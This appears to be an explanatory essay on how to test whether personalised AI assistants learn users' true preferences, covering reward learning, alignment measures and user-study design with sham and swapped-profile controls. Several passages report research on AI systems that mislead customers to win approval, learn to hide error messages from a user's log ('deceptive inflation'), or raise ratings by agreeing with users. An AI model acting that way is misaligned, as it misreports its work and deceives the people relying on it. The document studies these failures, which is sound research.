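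This resembles the shopping experiment, in which ratings fell once people learned they had bought the wrong product. The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers often identified the harm from expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs down. The exception was people who had come to believe something false. They mostly showed no sign of realising it, so they had no reason to change their rating. A later survey would not help if they still held the belief.

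Ratings also come from a self-selected group. Anthropic notes that users are more likely to rate conversations that are especially helpful or especially bad, so the data probably overrepresent both. Someone who follows bad advice and never returns leaves no second rating. The approval rates also do not show what the same people would have thought of a more careful reply, and someone who asks for a firm opinion may be pleased just to get one. A firm answer is not always harmful, and the researchers measured only a potential for harm.

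A company that watched only its user ratings could mistake a rise in them for steady progress. In the monthly figures, the share of ratings that were positive rose from 75.7 per cent in October 2024 to 83.7 per cent a year later, while disempowerment potential became more common in the same data. One trend need not have caused the other, because the models were improving over that period and the users and their topics were changing too.

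Approval data do not always push a system strongly in this direction. Sharma and colleagues took a model of human preferences that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Picking from more replies did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human preference data and found that the replies people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average, and that the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. The effect of training on approval therefore depends on who gives the ratings, what they rate, and what else the developers reward.

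### A score kept out of training

A company could avoid some of these problems by keeping one satisfaction survey out of training and every decision about which version to build or release. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing a finished system on human judgements that developers have held back, along with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. In the invented example, if the company chose a version at random and only then surveyed the tenants, the score would keep its high correlation with fit.

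However, keeping survey answers out of training is not enough if the survey measures the same kind of approval that the developers trained the system to win. Liang and colleagues trained their assistants on simulated customers, so none of the 200 participants' ratings were used in training. The immediate ratings still did not reveal which assistant misled people, because it had learned what generally pleases customers before they know the outcome. A new survey with a 7-point scale could fail in the same way for a chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

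A survey also loses its independence through repeated use. If the company rejects every version that scores below 6.2 and keeps building until one passes, it will always release a charming version, even if it never uses survey answers in training. Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts to block releases, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Without those other checks, blocking releases this way also selects for hearts.

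A survey has its original biases even if the company uses it only once, on a system that nobody has trained to win approval. In the word-puzzle experiment, people gave credit to an imaginary AI that nobody had trained to please anyone.

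## Which tests examine the learned objective itself?

Even a survey with none of these biases would cover only the flats the assistant has shown so far, so it could miss the swapped weights. The table scores each flat from 0 to 1 for quiet, commute and light, in that order. The tenant's weights are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the assistant's are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Flat | Marks | Tenant's own score | Assistant's score |
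|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet and bright | (1, 0.5, 1) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Noisy and dark | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Bright, above a bar | (0, 0.5, 1) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Quiet and dark | (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The tenant's reactions to the first two flats would fit both sets of weights. The error appears only when the assistant chooses between the last two and recommends the flat above the bar.

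### Many objectives behind the same behaviour

Researchers call this problem *partial identifiability*, which *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines as several reward functions being equally plausible given the feedback. The problem also arises with feedback other than ratings. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analysed several common kinds, including demonstrations and comparisons, and noted that even unlimited data often leave more than one candidate reward function.

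In an example from Knox and colleagues, a program can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning and of losing 10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the program should take it. If a win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the program should play safe. But in both cases, a person who compares the outcomes without error will rank winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing. The program therefore can't learn whether to gamble from these answers, however many it gets. Knox and colleagues prove that their regret model avoids this problem, but only by assuming that people judge the decision rather than its outcome.

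This ambiguity is sometimes harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that developers often don't need to find the true reward function, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome in a given application. For example, the swapped weights do no damage as long as the quiet flats are also the bright ones. But a developer who relies on this has to know in advance which flats the assistant will encounter.

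A related failure can occur even when developers supply the correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learns to reach a coin that is always in the same place. When the coin is moved, the agent may skilfully make its way to the wrong spot, keeping its abilities but pursuing a different goal from the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, which separates this failure from incompetence. The flat-finding assistant is similar, since it could find quiet flats if it had the right weights. Someone who rated the agent before the coin moved would have been right to give it a high score.

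### Users who see only part of what happened

The tenant can visit the flats, but many users see much less, like the customer who never learned that one of his T-shirt orders had not changed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what a system learns from such users. It assumes that a person sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whichever result seems better given that belief. A system that learns from these preferences in the usual way is rewarded for how good its work looks to the person.

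In one example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software while the user reads a log. The assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages, so when the log contains no message about a program, the user has to guess whether the assistant hid a failed installation or never attempted one. A user who thinks hiding is unlikely prefers the clean log to one with an error, so training teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. If the user is too suspicious, the assistant instead fills the log with detail the user doesn't want, because the user would otherwise assume it had skipped the work. They call this opposite fault *overjustification*.

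Lang and colleagues assume that the same events always look the same to the user. Under that assumption, they prove that any behaviour that looks best but is not must show at least one of these two faults when compared with behaviour that is best but does not look it.

Developers could try to correct for the user's limited view. In four simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that took account of what the user could see and believed found it in three, once by luck. Some ambiguity remains even with a perfect model of the user and unlimited comparisons. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant turned off error messages, so neither the user's preferences between logs nor an unbiased satisfaction score from the same user can show how much the user would object to turning them off.

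### Comparing weights and comparing results

Researchers who know the true objective can compare the learned one with it directly. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, used two measures of this kind. The first, called alignment, is the similarity between the true weights *w*\* and the learned weights *ŵ*:

alignment = (*ŵ* · *w*\*) / (‖*ŵ*‖ ‖*w*\*‖)

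The numerator is the sum of each learned weight multiplied by the matching true weight. Dividing by the lengths of the two weight vectors removes the effect of their overall size, so only the proportions among the weights matter. The result is 1 when the proportions are identical and −1 when they are identical except that every sign is reversed.

For the flats, the top line is 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.21 and the bottom line is 0.46, so the alignment is about 0.46. The baseline for comparison is 0.85, the alignment of an assistant that had learned nothing and gave quiet, commute and light equal weight. When all the weights are positive, even a poor guess can look fairly similar to the truth.

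The second measure, relative reward, concerns results:

relative reward = (true value of the option that *ŵ* picks) / (true value of the option that *w*\* picks)

If the choice is between the quiet, bright flat and the noisy, dark one, the first ranks higher under both sets of weights, and the relative reward is 0.85 / 0.85 = 1. If the choice is between the quiet, dark flat and the one above the bar, the assistant picks the one above the bar, and the relative reward is 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33. The assistant therefore scores perfectly or very poorly depending on which flats the tester includes. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest adding test situations that differ from those used in training.

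The two measures can disagree. In a simulation with a car, one method reached an alignment of only 0.76 after 20 questions, but the car drove as well as it would have with the true weights, because the remaining errors made no difference for that set of possible routes. Both measures require the true weights, so nobody can calculate either one for a real tenant.

### Predicting choices the system has not seen

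The third measure that Wilde and colleagues used needs only more answers from the same person. A *held-out choice* is one that researchers keep from the system and use only to test its predictions. They score the predictions by their log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what the person actually chose:

log-likelihood = log E[ P(held-out choices | *w*) ]

E is the average over all the weights to which the system still assigns some probability, with more probable weights counting more. Scores are zero or negative, and a score closer to zero is better.

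Suppose the tenant makes two held-out choices, each time picking the flat with the higher score by their own weights. The table uses the choice formula from the beginning with β = 10, which matches β = 1 when marks are out of 10:

| Source of the prediction | Chose quiet and bright over noisy and dark | Chose quiet and dark over the flat above the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's weights | −0.001 | −0.007 |
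| Assistant's weights | −0.001 | −5.0 |
| Coin toss | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Held-out choices are informative only if they include cases where plausible objectives disagree. If a developer held out a hundred choices like the first, the assistant would score very well despite its error. The second choice alone reveals the error. An assistant that thought the two sets of weights equally likely would score −0.69 on the second choice, the same as the coin toss, so the measure penalises a confident mistake far more than admitted uncertainty.

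Wilde and colleagues point out that the log-likelihood has no direct meaning in terms of results, so it is better for comparing methods than for judging one alone. Noise also distorts it. Under a model with high assumed noise, every answer has a reasonable probability, so wrong predictions lower the log-likelihood only slightly.

Two experiments used the measure, with 18 and 14 people teaching a robot to bring a drink. Some questions asked people which of two routes they preferred, or whether the two were "about equal", and others asked them to show on a slider how strongly they preferred one. After ten questions of one type, each person watched the route the robot would now take and rated the statement "The displayed trajectory fits my preferences on the task" from 1 to 5. Ten further slider questions served as the held-out test.

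The slider improved the predictions in both experiments (*p* < .001) but did not significantly change the ratings of the route. In the first experiment, the average rating was slightly higher without the slider. Ratings alone would have provided no evidence that the slider helped.

The ratings may still have been accurate. Both types of question may have led to a good route, just as imperfect weights produced perfect driving in the simulation, and each person rated only one route per method. The samples were also small, and a test made of slider answers may have favoured the method trained on them. But even if accurate, the ratings applied only to that one route, while the held-out questions covered a random range of others.

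### Comparing rankings

A person who cannot state their weights can often rank a few examples. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such rankings to calculate the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A trajectory is the full course of one attempt at a task. The coefficient compares the person's ranking of several trajectories with the ranking that a reward function gives them:

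coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

The tenant would rank the quiet, bright flat first, then the quiet, dark one, then the one above the bar, and the noisy, dark one last. The assistant swaps the middle two. Of the six possible pairs, five agree and one is reversed, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6), or 0.67. An assistant with equal weights would tie the middle two flats and get 5 / √(6 × 5), or 0.91, because a tie lowers the coefficient less than a reversal does.

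A fairly high coefficient, such as 0.67, can hide a serious mistake because every reversed pair counts the same. Muslimani and colleagues show this with a reward function that gives a car 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10 per cent chance of crashing is worth 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, though most people would prefer to stay parked. This is the only disagreement among six pairs, so the coefficient is again 0.67.

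The selection of examples matters as much here as it does for held-out choices. If the tenant ranked only the best and worst of the four flats, the assistant would score a perfect 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend examples of clearly different kinds of behaviour. In a simple game about finding food and water, 12 such examples gave nearly the same result as 1,200.

Muslimani and colleagues also tested whether the coefficient helps people who design reward functions. Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions on behalf of an expert. They chose the function that produced better results in 65 per cent of cases when they saw only the functions, and in 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficients. However, the "expert's" ranking came from the game's own measure of success and contained no human errors. The researchers warn that the coefficient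 can mislead if a person's ranking does not reflect what they believe.

Other researchers use the same formula to compare a learned reward function with a known one. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) calculates it on 500 trajectories in simulations of pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway driving. A fixed rule or a language model supplied the preferences, so a high coefficient there shows that the method recovered a rule it was given, not that it learned what a person wanted.

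### A driving test for objectives

Sometimes a developer needs only a yes or a no. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, proposed a kind of driving test, a short set of questions that a person could put to any robot. They count a robot as aligned if, in every situation *s*,

V\*(*s*) − V(*s*) ≤ ε

Under the person's own reward function, V\* is the most reward anyone could obtain from that situation onwards, and V is the reward the robot will obtain. ε is the shortfall the person is willing to accept. The robot can therefore pass the test with weights that differ from the person's, as long as they lead to equally good behaviour.

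The questions come from simple geometry. If a person prefers option A to option B, acceptable weights must satisfy

*w* · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

where Φ lists an option's features. The tenant's preference for the quiet, dark flat over the one above the bar gives a difference of (1, 0, −1), so the weight on quiet must be greater than the weight on light. The tenant's weights pass with 0.5 and the assistant's fail with −0.5. The preference for the quiet, bright flat over the noisy, dark one requires only that the weights on quiet and light add up to more than zero, and both sets pass.

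To build a short test, Brown and colleagues gather all the conditions that acceptable weights must meet and discard those that follow from the others. In a grid game with a goal, land and water, two questions were enough. One checked that the robot preferred reaching the goal to wandering over more land, and the other that it preferred crossing land to crossing water. Checking an objective can take far fewer questions than learning it, because the tester does not need to work out the robot's weights.

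In a driving simulation with a simulated person, the best tests classified every candidate reward function correctly, one of them with only six questions. A pilot study using real people's preferences produced a test that was 72 per cent accurate. The accuracy may have been lower because people answered inconsistently or because they cared about things missing from the list of features, but an initial pilot cannot show which.

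The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the robot uses the same features as the person, and that it acts on the same reward function it uses to answer the questions. The assistant that echoed the tenant would break the second assumption. If it had the tenant's opinion of each flat, it could answer every question correctly without having any weights. Watching the robot's actions instead of asking it questions avoids this problem but loses the guarantee, because the robot might act differently the next time the same situation arises.

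### Giving people a known objective

Researchers can know the true weights for real people by assigning those weights themselves. In an induced-objective study, they teach or pay participants to pursue a known goal, let a system learn from the participants' answers, and compare what it learned with the goal. Knox and colleagues used a delivery game in which reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each type of road carried a small penalty. Liang and colleagues similarly gave every shopper a required product feature.

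*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used assigned goals to compare three ways of choosing questions. The paper's own method, also called CRED, takes several sets of weights that could be true, works out what the robot would do under each, and creates new surroundings in which those behaviours would differ. For the flat-finding assistant, this would mean inventing a quiet, dark flat and a bright, noisy one even if the market had neither.

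Twenty-five people answered six questions per method in each of two tasks. In one, a robot carried coffee across a table and had to avoid passing over electronics. In the other, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads. The researchers measured accuracy by the correlation between the rewards that the assigned and learned weights gave to a wide range of possible outcomes, including ones that no participant had seen. The table gives medians:

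| Source of the questions | Accuracy, coffee | Accuracy, delivery | Mental workload | Ease of choosing (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 6.0 |
| Random routes in random surroundings | 0.75 | 0.57 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
| Robot's current best guess, with some variation | 0.51 | 0.38 | 2.33 | 5.0 |

CRED did best in every column, so here the most accurate method was also the most pleasant to use. Of the other two methods, asking about random routes produced more accurate weights than asking about the robot's best guess, but people found the random-route questions harder to answer and more tiring. A developer who chose between those two methods by ease of use would have picked the less accurate one. With 25 people, some of these differences could be due to chance, and even CRED's advantage over random routes in the coffee task was not statistically significant.

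In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) separated accuracy from user experience more clearly. They told 12 people that a robot carrying coffee should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and a person. The robot had already learned from simulated demonstrations that neglected one of these aims, such as keeping away from the laptop.

The researchers then made two improvements, separately and together. The first changed the robot's starting beliefs. It discarded what the demonstrations had implied about the neglected aim, so that its questions would concentrate on it. The second was an explanation that told people which aim the robot was unsure about and asked them to focus on it. After ten questions per task, the researchers measured how good the robot's favourite routes were by the assigned objective:

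| Version | Quality of the robot's favourite routes | Workload (0–100) | Average place in people's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither improvement | Lowest | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Better starting beliefs | Higher | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Explanation | Higher | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | Highest | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Better starting beliefs and the explanation each raised the quality of the routes by about the same amount on their own (*p* = 0.976 for the difference). But only the explanation reduced people's workload and made the questions seem easier and more understandable overall. With better starting beliefs, the robot learned more, but there was no sign that participants noticed.

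Participants rated the questions, not the behaviour the robot learned from their answers, so the experiment does not show that a satisfaction score for the robot itself would have missed the improvement. The differences in how people ranked the four versions were also not statistically significant. The result applies most directly to surveys given right after setup, before the user has seen many recommendations.

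The explanation also had a drawback that ratings of ease would not reveal. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named aim over the others, and another preferred to balance the aims without help. In simulations with one neglected aim, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because answers about that aim alone did not show the robot how to weigh it against the others.

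### Whose objective, and whose mistakes

An objective assigned by researchers is not the participant's own. In the coffee task, Tung and colleagues gave a weight of −2.0 to passing over electronics and −1.0 to the length of the route, but the instructions described the preferred behaviour in words. If a participant thought a slightly longer detour than the weights favoured was worthwhile, the researchers would have counted the difference as the robot's error. Tung and colleagues suggest that a few unusually poor results came from people who did not follow the instructions.

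A clear, fixed goal that the researchers have just explained is probably also easier to convey than a real preference. A tenant may not have decided how much each factor matters, because preferences can form while people answer questions. A method that fails to learn an assigned goal is therefore unlikely to do better with a real one, but a method that succeeds may still fail to learn real preferences.

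Held-out choices avoid this problem because they come from the person's own life, but they include the person's mistakes. If the tenant picks the flat they would like less one time in ten, an assistant with the right weights will still predict only nine in ten choices correctly. Developers can estimate this random error by asking some questions twice and checking how often the answers change.

Systematic mistakes are harder to catch. Suppose the tenant chooses from photographs, which show light well but not noise, and keeps picking bright flats that turn out to be noisy. Both the training choices and the held-out test choices would overstate how much the tenant cares about light. The assistant with the swapped weights would predict the held-out choices well, pass the test and recommend the flat above the bar. A low rating after a month of living there would be better evidence of the error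 than any number of further choices from photographs.

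## How can a user study separate fit from feeling heard?

A developer who only wants to check the assistant's weights can use held-out choices and skip the satisfaction survey. But a company with years of survey scores will want to know what those scores measure. To find out, researchers have to vary one influence on the score while holding the others constant. They need several precautions at once, because each rules out only some rival explanations.

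### A sham arm

Many user studies compare a new system with an older one. Kosch and colleagues point out that participants can often tell which is which, and that the instructions sometimes reveal it. A better comparison is with a sham, a system that appears to have the new function but doesn't. Kosch and colleagues searched a large library of computing research and found 27 relevant publications, only four of which had compared a working system with a sham.

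A sham arm controls for expectation and for the wish to please the researchers, as long as people expect as much from the sham as from the real system. Sandra, Olson and colleagues (2023), in *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, found that calling a sham treatment personalised strengthens its effect, so researchers have to present a sham assistant's recommendations as personal too. Describing the system modestly can't replace a sham arm, since Kloft and colleagues found that people still expected an AI to help after hearing bad things about it. Researchers can also ask people beforehand how well they think the assistant will do. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) recommends this after a study of computer mice, in which a false claim of AI support raised people's expectations but not their ratings after use.

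The sham also has to be as attentive as the real assistant. *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo* makes this point about psychotherapy, where a fair placebo would need an empathetic therapist who explains the treatment and expresses hope. If the sham assistant left out the friendly questions, it would differ from the real one in manner as well as in learning.

If the sham shows random flats, an assistant could beat it without knowing anything about the particular tenant. Some flats are damp or overpriced, and nearly everyone would dislike them, so the assistant would only need to have learned to avoid those.

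### A swapped profile

Researchers can remove that explanation by giving each person in the sham group recommendations computed from another user's answers. These recommendations are as good overall as the real group's, but they are tailored to someone else.

Medical researchers use the same idea in neurofeedback, a treatment in which people watch a display of their own brain activity and learn to control it. *A protocol for MIndfulness-based Neurofeedback to augment DBT psychotherapy* (Jones, Vandewouw and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the control group sees a recording of an earlier participant's feedback. Both groups therefore see the same amount of apparent success, which matters because success can motivate people and strengthen a placebo effect.

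Some comparisons come close to a swapped profile. *Leveraging Personalization To Facilitate Privacy* (2014) tested *MyPrivacy*, a system that recommended Facebook privacy settings. The study gave some users personal recommendations and others the most popular settings, and presented both sets as personalised. Of those with personal recommendations, 59 per cent said they were likely to apply them, compared with 47 per cent of those with popular settings. Because both sets had the same label, the gap is evidence of fit, although users only stated an intention.

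Swapping profiles doesn't explain the total score. If people give a score of 5.8 with their own profile and 5.6 with somebody else's, fit accounts for the 0.2 difference, but most of the 5.6 could still come from feeling heard, hope or good flats.

### Equal effort

All participants should do the same amount of work, so that pride in the work or annoyance at it can't cause a difference between groups. Researchers often neglect this. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* reviews 19 studies of brain training for older adults. Ten had no control group doing a comparable activity, and nine of those reported a benefit. Only four of the 19 measured what participants expected.

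Those nine benefits may be real, but *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* notes that weaker control conditions lead to larger measured effects. For the flat-finding assistant, a control group could spend the same time reading about the city instead of answering questions. That equalises time, but people may still feel more invested after describing themselves than after reading a guide.

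### Tone and agreement varied separately

Personalisation can change what a system recommends, how it speaks and whether it agrees with the user. A *factorial design* varies these features independently and includes every combination.

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in Britain discuss a contested topic with a chatbot that was either extroverted or introverted and either for or against the proposal. People were more satisfied when the chatbot shared their opinion. A shared personality did not have this effect, and introverts were less satisfied than extroverts with the introverted chatbot. A personalised assistant that picked up its users' opinions along with their tastes could therefore get higher satisfaction scores just by agreeing with them.

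Varying each feature independently also shows whether the effect of one depends on another. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, gave 407 people the same arguments against an expert recommendation and varied whether the chatbot was warm and whether it explained things in terms of the person's work or hobbies. Each feature alone made the chatbot less persuasive, but combining them restored its persuasiveness. A study that compared only the warm, tailored version with the plain one would have missed both effects. The researchers also checked how participants perceived the chatbot, because earlier work had found that people who think a chatbot is personalised tend to find it warmer. Without this check, an experiment meant to vary only tailoring could also vary perceived warmth without the researchers noticing.

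Ratings can also miss an effect on people's behaviour. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three shares, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI's evidence and preferred ranking did not depend on the person, but for half the participants it framed its arguments around their circumstances and values. This raised the proportion who changed their ranking from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent, with no detectable change in ratings of the AI's quality, correctness or trustworthiness. With 120 people in each group, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in ratings of about *d* = 0.36, so it could easily have missed a small one. Even so, the result is a good reason for researchers to record what people do as well as what they say about the system.

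### Blinding, hindsight and preregistration

Neither participants nor anyone who talks to them should know who is in which group, since an interviewer in Bangalore shifted participants' preferences just by saying one video player was hers. This blinding is easier with an assistant than in psychotherapy, where the therapist knows which treatment they are giving, because a computer can assign people to groups and run every session. The swapped profiles also need to exist before the experiment begins. *Neurofeedback-Linked Suppression of Cortical β Bursts Speeds Up Movement Initiation* explains that the researchers used earlier recordings of other people because borrowing signals from the treatment group would have required recording that group first, making double blinding impossible.

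As in the driving study, blinding cannot stop participants in every group from giving higher ratings because they want to please. People may also guess their group, so Jones and colleagues ask participants which treatment they think they received and how confident they are. In a study of swapped profiles, correct guesses would be ambiguous. A tenant may guess "my own profile" because someone revealed it, or because the flats suit them.

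Hope influences ratings less when users give them in hindsight, as the shopping assistant's customers showed when they rated it again after learning what they had bought. A tenant could rate a flat after viewing it and again after living there for a month, but only people who had moved in could give the later rating.

*Preregistration* means publishing the hypotheses, measures and analysis plan before collecting the data. It guards against researchers trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked. If a study has seven independent ratings and a change has no effect on any of them, the chance that at least one comes out significant at the usual 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 per cent. Researchers who preregister a poor measure could still mistake feeling heard for fit.

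### A matrix of traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske tested convergent and discriminant validity with a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table.

Suppose the traits are fit and feeling heard, and a study measures each with two methods. The first is a survey in which tenants rate the statements "It knows what I want" and "It listened to me". The second, which doesn't use tenants' ratings, measures fit by how many held-out choices the assistant predicts correctly, and feeling heard by having independent readers score each tenant's closing message for signs that the tenant felt heard. The correlations below are invented. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent each measure is with itself.

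| | Fit, survey | Heard, survey | Fit, held-out choices | Heard, readers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit, survey | (.85) | | | |
| Heard, survey | .75 | (.88) | | |
| Fit, held-out choices | .20 | .10 | (.80) | |
| Heard, readers' scores | .45 | .50 | .05 | (.78) |

The reliabilities are the highest figures in the table, as they should be. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) applies the same rule to assessments of physical strain at work. Different measures of the same trait should also agree. The two measures of feeling heard correlate at .50, but the two measures of fit correlate at only .20.

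That agreement should be stronger than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. The survey's fit question fails this test because it correlates .45 with the readers' scores for feeling heard and only .20 with held-out choices. The agreement should also be stronger than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. Both traits fail this second test because the two survey questions correlate .75 with each other. "It knows what I want" seems to be mainly another measure of feeling heard, or else both survey answers reflect general goodwill.

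The survey would look much better if its fit question correlated .60 with held-out choices, .30 with "It listened to me" and .20 with the readers' scores, because fit and feeling heard would then pass every comparison.

In practice, measures often fail the comparison with other traits measured by the same method. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies the matrix to six personality traits in language models that simulate users. Two measures of the same trait correlated significantly in 99 per cent of 360 tests, but only 71 per cent passed the same-method comparison. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the matrix's comparisons to 56 AI benchmarks.

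### Liking the interface and liking the choice

Schaffer, O'Donovan and Höllerer (2018), in *Easy to Please*, found a similar problem in surveys about recommender systems. They inferred from earlier studies that satisfaction with a recommended film and liking for the website could correlate above 0.7. The link should be weak, because a person can find a good film through an annoying website. Schaffer and colleagues suspected that some people are easier to please and give high ratings to everything.

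In the study, 526 people used a film website. Before seeing any recommendations, each person said how much they expected to enjoy each of ten random films and how satisfied they would be with it. They then rated at least ten films to show their tastes and spent at least 12 minutes choosing five to seven new ones to watch, either from the recommendations or by searching. Afterwards, with the website out of sight, they answered the same questions about the films they had chosen and rated the recommender.

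People rated how understandable and effective the recommender was, how much control they had, and how much they trusted it. These four ratings correlated with one another at 0.95 or more, so they are little evidence of four separate opinions. Schaffer and colleagues combined them into one measure of user experience, which had a correlation of 0.39 with satisfaction with the chosen films. This is well below 0.7, perhaps because people had chosen freely and answered about individual films.

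When the researchers modelled how much more people liked their chosen films than the random ones, the correlation with user experience fell to 0.06, not significantly different from zero. They conclude that this gain in satisfaction is independent of liking the interface.

The conclusion depends on how the analysis adjusts for the baseline, which is each person's ratings of ten random films. Using the baseline as a statistical control instead of subtracting it lowered the correlation only from 0.39 to 0.32. Subtraction is right if an easily pleased person rates random and chosen films higher by the same amount. If generosity raises ratings of random films more, subtraction removes too much. Statistical control may remove too little, because ratings of ten random films are an imperfect measure of how easily someone is pleased.

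A baseline is easy to collect. A tenant could rate a few random flats before meeting the assistant, and a 7 for the recommended flat would be weaker evidence of fit if the random ones had averaged 6. But Schaffer and colleagues measured only how much people expected to enjoy their films, and they suggest that an ideal study would ask again after people had watched them.

### People who leave no rating

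All these methods assume that people who answer the survey are like those who do not. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, studied 8,880 customer service conversations at a consumer-goods company. Customers rated 537 of them, or 6 per cent. The researchers had GPT-4.1 read every conversation and estimate the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5. Its estimates averaged 3.62 for rated conversations and 2.91 for the rest, which would put the overall average at about 2.95.

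The study comes from Dimension Labs, whose own platform produced the estimates, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that surveys miss a lot. The estimates correlated 0.65 with customers' own ratings, but the researchers could check this only for customers who had left one, so they acknowledge that the size of the gap is uncertain. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four AI judges did no better at predicting whether people would like personalised research reports than always guessing the most common answer.

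Hong and Potteiger also read the 83 conversations in which the model's estimate and the customer's rating differed by at least two points. In 29 of them, the customer rated the service well above the model's estimate, apparently because someone had listened, promised a next step or transferred them to a person. In 23 others, the assistant was polished but did not finish the task, and the customer gave a low rating where the model had estimated a high one. These customers were judging the result as well as the assistant's manner.

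A controlled study can have the same problem if people drop out. Suppose 100 tenants would have given an average rating of 5.0, but the ten who would have given a 2 leave before the survey. The average among the other 90 is 5.3. If a long questionnaire drives those ten away, the questionnaire will appear to have raised satisfaction. Researchers should pay everyone who finishes, regardless of their opinion of the assistant, and report how many people dropped out of each group.

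### A study of the flat-finding assistant

A full study could cross two features: whether the assistant asks questions, and whether it uses the tenant's own profile or somebody else's.

A week before the experiment, every participant fills in a general housing survey and chooses one flat from each of 20 pairs. The computer builds each person's profile from 12 of the choices and holds out the other eight. Four of the held-out pairs are ordinary, and the other four offer a choice between a quiet, dark flat and a bright, noisy one. Participants also repeat a few choices, which shows how consistent they are.

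The computer then randomly assigns people to four groups, all of which hear that the assistant gives personal recommendations. In two groups, the assistant asks tenants what they want, acknowledges their answers in a friendly way, and then discards them. The other two groups spend the same amount of time reading about the city. Finally, everyone sees a list of flats based on a profile from the earlier survey.

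Each person with a swapped profile sees the list made for someone in the corresponding own-profile group, so both groups see the same lists. This avoids a problem that Pieritz and colleagues raised about their mental-health app. They chose not to compare their sham with real personalisation because real recommendations are often better for some kinds of user than for others.

Suppose the average satisfaction scores, out of 7, are as follows:

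| | Own profile | Swapped profile | Effect of fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks questions | 5.8 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Asks no questions | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| Effect of asking | 0.9 | 0.9 | |

Of the 1.1-point gain between the top left group and the bottom right one, 0.9 points came from asking questions whose answers the assistant threw away. If the company had compared only those two groups, it might have credited the whole gain to learning.

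Some of that 0.9 may come from people hoping that their answers would improve the list, or enjoying the questions more than the reading, rather than from feeling heard. The survey should therefore ask how well the assistant listened. A further group could answer the questions after learning that their answers will not affect the list, much as some students in the goal-setting experiment spoke too late to change the goal. Repeating some of the held-out choices at the end would show whether the questions had changed what tenants want.

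### How many people the study needs

An effect of 0.2 points is hard to detect because people's ratings vary so much. If the standard deviation of the ratings is 1 point, the effect of fit is *d* = 0.2. The usual formula for the number of people in each of two compared groups is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The study needs about 390 people with their own profile and 390 with a swapped one. The comparison between asking and not asking uses the same people, so the total is about 785, or 196 in each of the four groups. Eder and colleagues aimed for the same effect size and power in their factorial study and calculated that they needed about 900 people.

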